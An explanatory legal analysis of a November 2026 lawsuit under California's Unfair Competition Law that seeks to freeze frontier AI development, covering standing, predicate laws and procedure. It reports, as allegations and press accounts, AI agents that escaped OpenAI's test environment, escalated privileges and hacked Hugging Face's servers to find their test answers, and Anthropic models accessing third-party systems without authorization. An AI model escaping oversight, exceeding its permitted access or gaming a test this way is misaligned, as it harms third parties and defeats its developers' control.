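# California's Unfair Competition Law and the November 2026 lawsuit to freeze frontier AI development

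## What is the lawsuit, and what law does it rest on?

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the AI business of SpaceX in San Francisco Superior Court, a California trial court. They want an injunction, a court order that would stop these companies from building AI systems more capable than the ones they had on that day. The five companies are leading developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and their products include ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The plaintiffs' only claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The UCL more often comes up in disputes over hidden fees, misleading labels or unpaid wages.

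The lead plaintiff is the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Its co-plaintiffs are Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; and the Alliance for Secure AI, whose legal name is Future Tech Insights Inc. The plaintiffs are suing seven legal entities from five developer groups: OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation; SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. and SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC; Anthropic PBC; Google LLC; and Meta Platforms, Inc.

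Irreplaceable Education Fund's 63-page *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists three lawyers on its first page. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, runs his own firm in Newark and needs the court's permission to appear in California for this one case. Jason Harrow of Gerstein Harrow LLP practises in Los Angeles. Tyler Whitmer works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology in Washington and is licensed in California.

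### The factual case

The plaintiffs allege that AI systems are already acting without authorization, and that the people who build them have been warning for years that much worse could follow.

The first part begins with an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own instead of only answering questions) allegedly escaped the protected environments in which OpenAI was running them, reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs add that OpenAI took days to notice. They also cite press reports of four other episodes: an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and the bypassing of a paywall to access Georgia's vote count data. They allege that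 several developers were by then investigating similar events, first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands.

The July incident does not depend on the plaintiffs' word. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported as fact that ChatGPT had hacked into another AI company on its own that month. The number of agents, the delay in discovery and the count in the thousands are allegations in the case, and an event under investigation is not yet a confirmed attack. Getting around a paywall is also far less serious than breaking into a health database, and the plaintiffs themselves describe the New Mexico episode as an attempt.

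In the news reports that the plaintiffs cite, three of these five episodes involve OpenAI's systems and two involve Anthropic's. None involves the other three defendants, Google, Meta and SpaceX. An injunction against a defendant addresses what that defendant does or proposes to do, so the plaintiffs will need either evidence about each company's own systems or a theory that trying to build more capable AI is wrongful no matter who does it.

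The second part of the story consists of quotations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent in 2025. Elon Musk of SpaceX compared AI development to "summoning the demon" in 2014 and spoke of "civilization destruction" in 2023. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has acknowledged concerns about misuse in cyberattacks and biology, and about whether humanity keeps control of superintelligence. In a published paper, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as plausible by 2030 and listed among its possible harms some that could permanently destroy humanity. The plaintiffs define AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human intelligence in most or all cognitive domains.

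Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs quote Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2015 that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that great companies would arise in the meantime. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an essay by a Hawaii resident who had brought his own case, includes a fuller version of the sentence, which begins with "I think" and has a "sort of" in the middle. The essayist grants that Altman was probably joking. Altman also made the remark in June 2015, half a year before OpenAI existed, so it makes a poor admission by the company. The plaintiffs also quote a more sober blog post from the same year, in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, though this too predates the company.

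Amodei's figure is harder to dismiss because he gave it recently and while running one of the defendants. But "really, really badly" is vague and could cover outcomes well short of extinction. The figure is also a forecast about AI as a whole, not about what Anthropic in particular will do.

The newest item, and the one with the most legal formality behind it, is the amended registration statement Anthropic filed on November 10, two days before the suit, for its sale of shares to the public. According to the plaintiffs, the company told investors in it that a catastrophic AI incident could do harm on a scale that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite. Companies write such passages defensively because they can be penalized under securities law for leaving a risk out, and disclosing a risk is not the same as predicting it. Still, Anthropic is legally responsible for what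 it says in the document.

If a court accepted all these quotations, they would mainly prove that the defendants understood the danger. It would be hard for a company to call a catastrophe unforeseeable after its chief executive had estimated the odds of something like it. But the plaintiffs also have to identify a law that the defendants have broken, and the quotations don't do that.

### The practices under attack and the order requested

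Bot Mutiny, in *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. Bot Mutiny is a small AI news site, but it worked from the complaint. The five are:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems carry out the research that produces more capable AI systems;
- the attempt to build artificial general intelligence, or a superintelligence beyond it;
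- deploying advanced systems that carry a risk of catastrophe;
- deploying systems that break into other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The first two items target research and development, before any customer uses a product. The hacking item comes closest to the incidents in the complaint, but the fit is imperfect. In the July episode, the agents allegedly got out of an environment inside OpenAI. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, likewise describes models escaping from testing environments. The defendants will probably dispute whether a company "deploys" a system by running it internally. The catastrophic risks lie mostly in the future. Public Citizen's press release, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), puts bioweapons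 next to cyberattacks in its headline, but the complaint's opening list of incidents includes no biological one, and bioweapons appear there in the warnings.

The plaintiffs want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The first would bar the defendants from developing or deploying AI systems more capable than any they had when the lawsuit was filed. The second would keep AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research and development toward more capable systems.

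### The statute

The UCL begins at section 17200 of the California Business and Professions Code, which defines unfair competition to include "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", along with misleading advertising. Because "or" joins the three adjectives, courts treat them as separate grounds, which lawyers call prongs, and a plaintiff who proves any one of them has proved a violation.

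Under the UCL's unlawful prong, a business that breaks another rule in the course of its trade, whether a statute, a regulation or a court-made doctrine, also violates the UCL. The rule it broke is called the predicate law, and a plaintiff can often sue under the UCL even when the predicate law itself gives private citizens no right to sue. The unfair prong covers conduct that no specific rule forbids, and California courts have never quite agreed on the test for it. Under the fraudulent prong, a plaintiff must show that a practice is likely to deceive members of the public, which is easier to prove than ordinary fraud.

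The main violation the nonprofits allege appears to be public nuisance, which means a substantial and unreasonable interference with health, safety or the use of property that affects a community or many people. Claims Journal reports that they accuse the companies of creating a nuisance through their practices, citing both past incidents and future harm. According to ABC News, they allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems.

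Section 17203 allows a judge to enjoin anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition. The phrase "proposes to engage" is especially important to these plaintiffs because much of what they fear has not happened.

Public officials and private parties can both enforce the law. The state attorney general, district attorneys, and some city attorneys and county counsel can seek an injunction and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. California's attorney general has separately sued OpenAI over allegedly deceptive safety claims and the development of models that could put the public at risk (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). Private plaintiffs can win an injunction and restitution, meaning the return of money or property that the defendant took from them, but not penalties or damages. Since voters passed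 Proposition 64 in 2004, private plaintiffs must also have lost money or property themselves. The nonprofits say they meet this requirement because they had to divert resources from other planned work.

### How a law about competition came to protect the public

The Unfair Competition Law's name is misleading, since none of the four nonprofits competes with Google. In older American law, "unfair competition" meant a wrong between rivals, typically one merchant passing off goods as another's.

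The California statute started as an amendment to a rule about injunctions. Section 3369 of the state's 1872 Civil Code barred judges from using injunctions to enforce criminal law, except in cases of nuisance. In 1933 the legislature added unfair competition as a second exception, and defined it to include unfair or fraudulent business practices and misleading advertising. Nuisance and unfair competition, which the nonprofits now join in one claim, were in the same sentence of the code for 44 years.

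Courts soon began to extend unfair competition law beyond disputes between competitors. *American Philatelic Society v. Claibourne* (1935) concerned a dealer who altered common postage stamps to look like rare ones. The California Supreme Court held that the rules of unfair competition rest on the public's right to protection from deceit as well as on competitors' property rights. In 1963 the legislature added the word "unlawful" to the statute, which lets plaintiffs "borrow" a violation of another law as the basis for a claim. The AI plaintiffs rely on this mechanism.

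The decisive case was *Barquis v. Merchants Collection Association* in 1972. Debtors accused a collection agency of systematically suing in the wrong counties, in breach of state rules on where a creditor may sue, so that distance would keep them from defending themselves and the agency would win by default. The agency argued that the section did not apply because nobody had lost a sale to a competitor and the case did not involve deceptive marketing. The court disagreed, holding that "unlawful business practice" covered anything that can properly be called a business practice and that the law forbids. It also held that the section protected consumers and the public as well as competitors. The justices thought the legislature had deliberately chosen broad words so that judges could deal with "new schemes which the fertility of man's invention would contrive", a phrase repeated from the stamp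 case.

In 1977 the legislature moved the provisions from the Civil Code to the Business and Professions Code, where they begin at section 17200. The move left their substance largely unchanged, and *Barquis* remains the starting point for the unlawful prong.

This history partly answers one possible objection, that a competition statute does not apply to AI safety. In *Barquis*, the forbidden act was clear because the rules specified where creditors could sue and the agency allegedly filed elsewhere. The court's definition requires a business practice, and it requires that the law forbid that practice. The nonprofits should have little trouble with the first requirement, since these companies develop and deploy AI as their business. The dispute will be over whether existing law forbids them from doing so.

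### From complaint to trial

A complaint is one side's account, and filing it proves nothing. Each defendant has 30 days to respond after the plaintiffs formally deliver it. In state court, the likely response in a case like this is a demurrer, a request to dismiss because the facts alleged, even if true, break no law. The judge takes no evidence at that point and assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, but doesn't have to accept their legal conclusions. For example, the judge would assume that agents entered a government database, but not that the entry was a public nuisance. A claim that catastrophe is likely doesn't fit clearly into either category, and the defendants will presumably call it speculation.

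So the court could make its first serious ruling without deciding how dangerous frontier AI is. If the judge sustains the demurrer, the plaintiffs can usually amend their complaint. If no amendment could help, the judge dismisses the case, and the plaintiffs may appeal. If the judge overrules the demurrer, the defendants must answer the allegations one by one, and discovery begins. Each side can then demand documents and sworn testimony from the other, so AI developers could have to hand over internal safety records. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, which is a decision without trial when the evidence leaves no real factual dispute.

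A judge would try the case without a jury, because the California Supreme Court held in 2020, in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court*, that parties have no right to a jury under the UCL. A permanent injunction could come only with the final judgment, possibly years after filing. The plaintiffs could ask earlier for a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case is pending, but press accounts from the first week mention no such motion.

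The latest reports show little progress in the case. The copy of the complaint on Platkin's website leaves the case number blank. Claims Journal reports that Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond. On November 13, Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no defendant's response on file. Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026), published on November 18, mentions no ruling either. This lack of activity means little, because even a defendant that received the papers on the day of filing would have until mid-December to respond.

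## Can four nonprofits sue under this law?

At least one of them probably can, although their case is stronger against OpenAI and Anthropic than against Google, Meta and SpaceX. For decades, standing (the right to bring a claim) was hardly an obstacle under the UCL. Section 17204 used to let any person sue on behalf of "the general public", even if the practice had not harmed that person, so the four nonprofits could have argued their claims about AI without first showing that they had been harmed.

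### What Proposition 64 changed

Such an open rule also suited lawyers who wanted quick settlements. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (2023), Justice Evans cites the 2004 voter guide, in which supporters of Proposition 64 complained that attorneys were filing "frivolous lawsuits against small businesses" with no client and no evidence that anyone had been harmed. The measure's opening findings objected to lawsuits for clients who had never used the defendant's product, seen its advertising or otherwise dealt with it. The California Supreme Court has since called the suits voters wanted to stop "shakedown lawsuits."

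Under the amended section 17204, a private plaintiff must show an "injury in fact" and a loss of "money or property" "as a result of" the practice it is suing over. "Injury in fact" is a term from federal constitutional law for a harm that is concrete, personal to the plaintiff, and either actual or imminent. "Money or property" excludes noneconomic harm, and "as a result of" requires a causal link between the loss and the practice.

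In the AI case, the plaintiffs' greatest fear is that AI could kill everyone, but that fear doesn't give them standing because it hasn't cost them money or property. A few weeks of staff time might be enough to establish standing.

A plaintiff in federal court must show that the order it wants would probably fix its injury. Proposition 64 left this requirement out of section 17204, so the defendants can't defeat the nonprofits' standing by arguing that developers elsewhere would keep working during a freeze. They can still use that argument against the injunction itself.

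### How small the loss can be

*Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011) was about door locks with an allegedly false "Made in U.S.A." label. There was nothing wrong with the locks, and the buyers had received them in return for their money. The California Supreme Court still found an economic injury, because the buyers would not have paid that price, or perhaps bought the locks at all, if the label had been accurate. The court asked only for an "identifiable trifle" of loss and did not require an exact figure. (It also said that the amount must be "nontrivial", which sits awkwardly with "trifle".)

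The *Kwikset* court gave several examples of economic injury and left the list open. Advocacy groups rely on the example of having to pay for a transaction that would "otherwise have been unnecessary". They usually haven't bought anything from the defendant, but they can say that its conduct forced them to spend money.

### The doctors and the insurer

A harder question is whether an organization that chooses to spend money fighting a practice has "lost" that money because of the practice. The California Supreme Court answered it in the *Aetna* case.

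The health insurer Aetna contracts with a network of doctors at agreed rates. In 2009 it introduced a policy to reduce referrals outside the network, including action against doctors who kept making them after a warning. Aetna said some doctors were sending patients to facilities in which they had a financial interest. The California Medical Association, founded in 1856 and with more than 37,000 members by its own count, heard about the policy from its members in 2010 and thought Aetna was interfering with doctors' medical judgment.

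The association's general counsel estimated that its staff then spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy, writing a three-page guide for doctors, dealing with Aetna on behalf of those affected and asking two state regulators to step in. In July 2012 the association sued for an injunction.

Aetna argued that the association had lost nothing because the policy applied to doctors, not to the association. The trial court granted summary judgment for Aetna, and the Court of Appeal affirmed. The appeal judges reasoned that the staff had only done their usual work of helping members. If that were enough to sue, any advocacy group could sue over its members' injuries, and voters had ended such suits in 2004.

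The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Evans explained that every organization has limited resources, so the hours it gives to one project must come from another project or from extra staff. The association would have paid its salaried employees anyway, but it lost the value of the other work they would have done. Lawyers call this theory of loss "diversion of resources."

The holding covers only an organization that already had a genuine mission and that incurs costs responding to conduct it perceives as unfair competition and as a threat to that mission. Those costs must be independent of UCL litigation and preparations for it. The word "perceives" helps plaintiffs because a judge can find standing without first deciding whether the conduct was unlawful. The court decided only that the doctors had enough evidence for a trial on standing.

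A commentary on JD Supra said the California Supreme Court had "opened the door" to organizations that choose to divert resources, and Mondaq's *California Supreme Court Ruling Suggests Easier Opportunities to Create Organizational Standing* concluded that such groups would find it substantially easier to sue.

In *Aetna*, the California Supreme Court relied partly on *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman*, a 1982 federal case about housing discrimination. The U.S. Supreme Court weakened that support in 2024 by reading *Havens* narrowly in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*. The AI companies may ask California's courts to read it narrowly too, but the San Francisco judge has to follow *Aetna* unless the California Supreme Court or the state's voters change the rule.

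### What the nonprofits gave up

Press accounts describe the plaintiffs' loss only in general terms. ABC News reports their claim that they diverted resources to counter dangers from "each of the companies'" models. According to EconoTimes, the complaint describes Irreplaceable as having shifted resources from other work to AI risks. Neither outlet names a cancelled project or gives a figure for hours or money. A general description may be enough to survive a demurrer, but the nonprofits will eventually need something comparable to the doctors' evidence, which included a guide, a letter to regulators and an estimate of hours.

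The four groups are in quite different positions.

Public Citizen has the longest record of the four, and its website covers drug prices, health care, trade, climate, elections and the Pentagon budget. Ralph Nader clearly didn't found it to sue AI companies, and an employee who moved from drug pricing to AI has plainly left other work undone. Public Citizen has members but can't rely on their injuries, because the California Supreme Court held in 2009 that an organization suing under the UCL must have suffered a loss itself.

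Public Citizen's broad mission could make it harder to establish standing. In *Aetna*, the insurer's lawyers imagined a group called "Californians for Fair Competition" that could claim almost any business practice threatened its mission. Justice Evans answered that such a group would struggle to establish standing unless its mission was focused enough to make sense apart from UCL litigation. In response, Public Citizen can point to half a century of work, some of it already about AI, including material on how competition between AI companies harms the climate.

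Heat Initiative works on children's safety, so it also has other projects from which it could divert resources. But it has to explain how the practices challenged in this suit threaten that mission. The connection would be easy to see in a case about chatbots that harm children, though it is less obvious in a case about AI systems that do AI research.

The Alliance for Secure AI can easily show a connection between its mission and frontier AI development, since AI security is in its name. It will have difficulty showing that it had other work from which to divert resources.

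Irreplaceable is an awkward lead plaintiff because it is so new. In August 2026 its profile on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist, titled *Irreplaceable*, began with "We are building a new organization" and listed openings for an operations director, a digital manager and an organizing director. On its website, the group calls itself a "New Advocacy Organization for AI Regulation" and campaigns for "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", by which it means preventing the development of AI that poses existential risks. Companies had been building frontier AI for years by then, so the group adopted its mission in response to an existing practice.

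*Aetna* doesn't settle whether a group that forms because of the conduct it opposes meets the requirement of a preexisting mission. The doctors' goals were far older than the insurer's policy, so the court didn't need to decide that question. Its stated concern was pretext, meaning a mission adopted to create standing. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* is evidence that the group didn't adopt its mission to bring a UCL claim. The plan sets out yearly steps toward legislation, from recruiting supporters in 2026 to binding federal rules by January 1, 2030, and doesn't mention lawsuits.

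It is also unclear whether the money belonged to the plaintiff, Irreplaceable Education Fund, because the website and the plan carry only the name Irreplaceable. If the two are separate legal entities, the fund will have to show a loss of its own.

### Has an AI group that opposes AI diverted anything?

The companies will probably argue that Irreplaceable and the Alliance exist to warn about AI, and that they lost nothing by doing so. The Court of Appeal used similar reasoning against the doctors, but the Supreme Court rejected it. The medical association's general counsel had described the association as "especially active" on insurers' interference with medical judgment, so opposing Aetna was well within its normal work. The hours it spent opposing Aetna still counted because it would otherwise have spent them on other work for its members.

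So the test is whether the group left other work undone. Irreplaceable could show this because much of its plan is about data centers, electricity bills, layoffs and children. If an organizer was due to spend September recruiting people who were angry about their power bills, and instead spent it answering questions about AI agents that had broken into government websites, that would be a diversion. Continuing to campaign for a slowdown would not count, since the group already meant to do that. The Alliance would have to show that it set aside other AI work, such as a report that it postponed.

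The records needn't be perfect. Aetna argued that the court should disregard the general counsel's later estimate because an employee of the medical association had testified that cost figures weren't available. The justices saw no contradiction and accepted the estimate.

### Did the nonprofits inflict the loss on themselves?

Aetna argued that an advocacy group loses money because it chooses to advocate, and that this choice breaks the chain of causation. The court ruled that the association's voluntary response could still be a result of the policy, because it was foreseeable that doctors would tell their association about the policy and that the association would fight it. Justice Evans also doubted that the stricter causation rules of negligence law apply to UCL standing, but left that question open.

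The executives' warnings are more useful for showing that the nonprofits can sue than for identifying a law that was broken, because a company whose chief executive has publicized a danger should expect safety groups to spend money addressing it.

But the court adopted a limit from the federal cases: an organization can't create an injury by paying to fix a problem that would otherwise not affect it. The doctors' association had members who were facing Aetna's threats. The AI plaintiffs seem to have no members in a similar position, or at least press reports mention none. Their best precedent is a 2015 appeals case that the *Aetna* court relied on, *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. LT Napa Partners*. The Animal Legal Defense Fund had campaigned for California's ban on selling foie gras. When it discovered that a Napa restaurant was still serving the dish, it took staff off other projects to investigate,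 and they spent months trying to persuade local authorities to enforce the ban. The appeals court accepted this as an economic injury, and in *Aetna* the justices said it didn't matter whether the sales affected any of the group's members.

However, a federal appeals court held in 2005 that a group has no standing if the only thing under threat is its "pure issue-advocacy", though it later said the question was still open. Justice Evans did not have to resolve it because the doctors' association also served its members, the profession and public health. Irreplaceable mainly organizes and lobbies, which is very close to pure advocacy. The plaintiffs can fairly answer that the work that counted toward standing included the doctors' letter to regulators and the animal group's pressure on the Napa authorities. But both of those organizations were objecting to specific conduct by a specific business.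 A group that objects to the speed of frontier AI development has a weaker claim that anyone interfered with its work.

Timing may be a bigger problem for the nonprofits than any of this. Money spent on a lawsuit, or on preparing one, doesn't count as an injury. In *Two Jinn v. Government Payment Service* (2015), a licensed bail agency had paid to investigate an unlicensed company, and the court held that the cost was not an injury because the agency had been collecting evidence for its own case. The doctors had worked on Aetna's policy for about two years before they sued. The AI nonprofits filed roughly four months after the July incident, and they cite one episode that the press first reported on October 25, 18 days before they filed. A court could easily see the time their staff spent studying these incidents in the autumn as work on the complaint. Their best evidence would be public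 guides, letters to regulators or briefings from before they had lawyers on the case.

### Five developers and one loss

The plaintiffs also have to connect their loss to each company they want to restrain. The episodes at the start of the complaint involve OpenAI and Anthropic. If a nonprofit changed its autumn plans because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, it is hard to see how Meta caused the expense. Meta could argue that the nonprofit would have spent the same money if Meta had never built an AI model.

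*Kwikset* partly helps the plaintiffs, because the amount lost can be tiny and needs no precise measurement. They don't have to divide a budget into five shares. A modest amount of paid time on each developer would be enough, such as a few days spent analyzing Meta's plans for superintelligence or writing to SpaceX. They could also argue that they were responding to a race, and that every company in it adds to its speed. In injury cases with overlapping causes, California courts ask whether each cause was a substantial factor in the harm, and a judge might apply that test here. *Aetna* left the exact causal standard undecided and involved only one defendant.

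A similar problem arises because *Kwikset* requires an economic injury from the specific practice being challenged, and Bot Mutiny's summary of the complaint lists five practices. Hours spent on the hacking incidents support a challenge to systems that hack, but they give much less support to a challenge to recursive self-improvement, which the second requested order would stop. For that challenge, a careful plaintiff would want separate evidence of work on recursive self-improvement done before the suit.

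If the plaintiffs can't make these connections, they will likely be left with a smaller case against OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly about past incidents.

### Is one plaintiff enough, and whom can it sue for?

The suit can very likely proceed if only one of the four nonprofits has standing. Federal courts generally allow a request for an injunction once one plaintiff has standing, since additional plaintiffs would not change the order. The same reasoning fits the UCL, although *Aetna* involved only one plaintiff and did not directly resolve the question. Section 17204 requires each private plaintiff to show its own loss, so the judge could dismiss Irreplaceable and let Public Citizen continue. Public Citizen would then need to show a loss traceable to every remaining defendant.

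Since Proposition 64, section 17203 has also required a private plaintiff who sues on behalf of other people to follow the procedures for a class action, in which one party represents a defined group with shared interests. Those procedures would be very hard to follow for a group consisting of everyone whom AI might harm. But the California Supreme Court held in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017) that a plaintiff with standing of its own may seek an injunction that mainly benefits the public, and that doing so doesn't make the case a representative action.

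Aetna tried to avoid *McGill* by arguing that the injunction the doctors' association sought would mainly serve its own members, and Justice Evans did not resolve that dispute. The argument would be harder for the AI companies to make, because a freeze would protect Public Citizen's supporters no more than anyone else, and the plaintiffs are not asking for money on other people's behalf.

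## Which laws could make frontier AI development an "unlawful" business practice?

Even a nonprofit with standing has to show that the companies broke a law, unless it relies on the vaguer unfair prong. These plaintiffs use both the unlawful and the unfair prong, according to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). Under the unlawful prong, their claim about AI agents that break into other people's computers is plausible, though it will be hard to prove that the companies had the required state of mind. Their claim about training more capable models is much weaker, because no statute forbids such training.

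### Borrowing a law that private parties can't enforce

In the 1990s a company called Stop Youth Addiction accused the supermarket chain Lucky Stores of selling cigarettes to minors. Penal Code section 308 made such sales a crime and let local government lawyers sue for fines, but it gave private parties no right to sue. Lucky argued that the legislature had left enforcement to officials. It also cited the newer STAKE Act, which put a state agency in charge of enforcing the ban on sales to minors.

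In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let the suit proceed because the UCL itself gave Stop Youth Addiction the right to sue, even though section 308 did not. Lucky could block the suit only by showing that another law barred it, and the majority found no such bar in section 308 or the STAKE Act. Stop Youth Addiction would fail the Proposition 64 test today because it had lost nothing itself, but Proposition 64 changed only who may sue and did not change the borrowing rule.

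In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), customers said the bank had raised account fees without the disclosures that the federal Truth in Savings Act requires. The bank had a better argument than Lucky. Congress had once let customers sue under that act but later repealed the provision, so the bank could argue that Congress had deliberately ended private suits. The California Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the customers. It reasoned that a UCL plaintiff enforces the UCL, with its own limited remedies, rather than the borrowed statute. Congress had also kept a clause preserving state laws on the same subject if they were consistent with the federal act.

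Both decisions help the AI plaintiffs. The main anti-hacking laws allow private suits only by those who suffered a loss from an intrusion, and press reports mention no break-in at any of the four nonprofits. Under *Stop Youth Addiction*, the nonprofits can probably base a UCL claim on those laws anyway, and *Rose* shows that the underlying law can be federal. A single incident may be enough, because since 1992 the UCL has covered any unlawful business "act" as well as any practice.

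But a plaintiff who borrows a law must prove everything that law requires. A California appeals court held in *Krantz v. BT Visual Images* (2001) that UCL claims of this kind "stand or fall" with the underlying claims. The plaintiff only has to meet the civil standard of proof, more likely than not, and doesn't need a criminal conviction. The UCL has no mental-state requirement of its own, but the plaintiff must prove any that the borrowed law contains. Section 308 covered sellers who merely should have known that the buyer was a minor, while the hacking laws require more than that.

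### Why carelessness alone may not count

Much of what the nonprofits describe sounds like negligence. They say companies build systems they don't fully understand and test them without adequate controls. Negligence is mostly common law, which judges developed case by case, and courts disagree about whether a common-law wrong alone makes a business practice "unlawful."

In *Saunders v. Superior Court* (1994), a California appeals court included "court-made" law among the kinds of law a plaintiff can borrow, and later courts have often repeated its list. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, accepted a common-law claim as the basis for a UCL claim in *CRST Van Expedited v. Werner Enterprises* (2007), in which one trucking company accused another of poaching its drivers. But in *Shroyer v. New Cingular Wireless* (2010), the same court rejected a customer's UCL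 claim based on a breach of contract because the customer had alleged only a common-law violation.

The doubts are sensible because a criminal statute forbids an act in advance, while negligence law mostly determines who pays after somebody gets hurt. If every careless act or broken contract were also an unlawful business practice, lawyers could turn almost any private dispute with a business into a UCL case.

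Civil Code section 1714, which puts the duty of ordinary care into a statute, probably isn't enough for the plaintiffs, because it makes people responsible for injuries they have caused and doesn't prohibit a risky activity that has injured nobody. The common-law rule of strict liability for unusually dangerous activities has a similar shortcoming. A company that blasts rock has to pay for the damage however careful it was, but it may keep blasting. Public nuisance is a safer choice, since California defines it by statute and makes it a crime.

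### Matching the five practices to laws

Bot Mutiny lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful but doesn't match them to particular laws. Press accounts name only one predicate, public nuisance. In the table, "reported" means that the press attributes the theory to the complaint as a whole, and "unconfirmed" means that the law fits the practice but no press account says the plaintiffs rely on it.

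| Practice | Possible predicate law | Does a statute forbid this conduct specifically? |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | Public nuisance (reported) | No |
| Trying to build AGI or superintelligence | Public nuisance (reported) | No |
| Deploying systems that carry a risk of catastrophe | Public nuisance (reported); SB 53, if a company breaks its own published safety framework (unconfirmed) | Only in part |
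| Deploying systems that hack third parties | Penal Code section 502 and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (unconfirmed) | Yes, if the company had the required state of mind |
| Deploying systems that can escape control | The same two computer laws, once a system reaches someone else's computer (unconfirmed) | Not the escape itself |

Existing criminal laws are hard to apply to catastrophic risks from AI development because they target the people who cause the catastrophe. Federal law, for example, makes it a crime to knowingly develop a biological agent for use as a weapon. An AI model that might help someone do so isn't a biological agent, and its developer presumably doesn't want anyone to use it that way.

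Escape is a less obvious case. According to the public broadcaster KQED, OpenAI's models got out in July by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, gaining higher privileges and moving from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network until they found one with internet access. A company generally has permission to use its own computers, so it is hard to call this illegal hacking until the models enter a computer that belongs to someone else.

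California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleges that the company's agents were already outside their test environment and misusing third parties' resources in the weeks before the attack that made the news. If so, the nonprofits may not need to limit their case to that attack.

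### What the hacking laws forbid

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the CFAA prohibits obtaining information by "intentionally" accessing a protected computer without authorization or beyond the access allowed. In practice, almost any computer connected to the internet is a protected computer.

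In *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Schwarz describes Penal Code section 502 as California's equivalent of the federal act. It usually requires that a person act "knowingly," which under the Penal Code means knowing the relevant facts, even if the person doesn't know the act is illegal. Section 502 suits the nonprofits better than the federal act in several ways. It applies to a person who knowingly and without permission accesses "or causes to be accessed" a computer, and it separately covers unauthorized use of computer services. Another provision treats someone who causes access across a border as having personally accessed the computer in both places, which could matter for the Australian health database.

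*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents in the July attack used stolen credentials and an undiscovered vulnerability to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a person had done this on purpose, a prosecutor would have had little trouble charging them. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that by early August, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorized access to the production systems of three organizations during cybersecurity evaluations.

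The other episodes in the nonprofits' complaint vary in strength as evidence of hacking. The false report to the Philadelphia police didn't involve an intrusion. The failed break-in at the University of New Mexico may be harder to use than a successful one, because federal and California law generally punish an attempt only if its purpose was to commit the crime. The Georgia episode depends partly on whether the paywall was a real barrier to access, because the Ninth Circuit has held that the CFAA probably doesn't cover data that a website leaves open to everyone.

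### Whose intrusion was it?

Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs say that the defendants' systems are "already autonomously breaking the law." This is legally wrong because an AI system isn't a legal person, so only the company or its employees can commit a crime. Calling the systems autonomous could also hurt the plaintiffs' case, since the more independently the agents acted, the harder it is to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack or knew about it.

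If a human employee hired to test security had broken into Hugging Face, the relevant intent would have been the employee's, and a court could then have held the employer responsible. An AI agent has no legally recognized intent to attribute to the company, so the plaintiffs have to look for intent among the people who set up the test.

City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the cyber capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an isolated environment. The company apparently wanted the models to hack permitted targets inside that environment. But the models targeted Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to their test, KQED reports.

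In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm that spread far faster than he expected and crashed computers across the country. He argued that he hadn't intended the damage, but in *United States v. Morris* (1991) a federal appeals court upheld his conviction, ruling that the law required intent to gain access but not intent to cause damage. The plaintiffs can cite *Morris* to show that people can be legally responsible for software that behaves unexpectedly. However, Morris designed his worm to enter computers without permission, while OpenAI will say that it never intended its agents to touch Hugging Face's computers.

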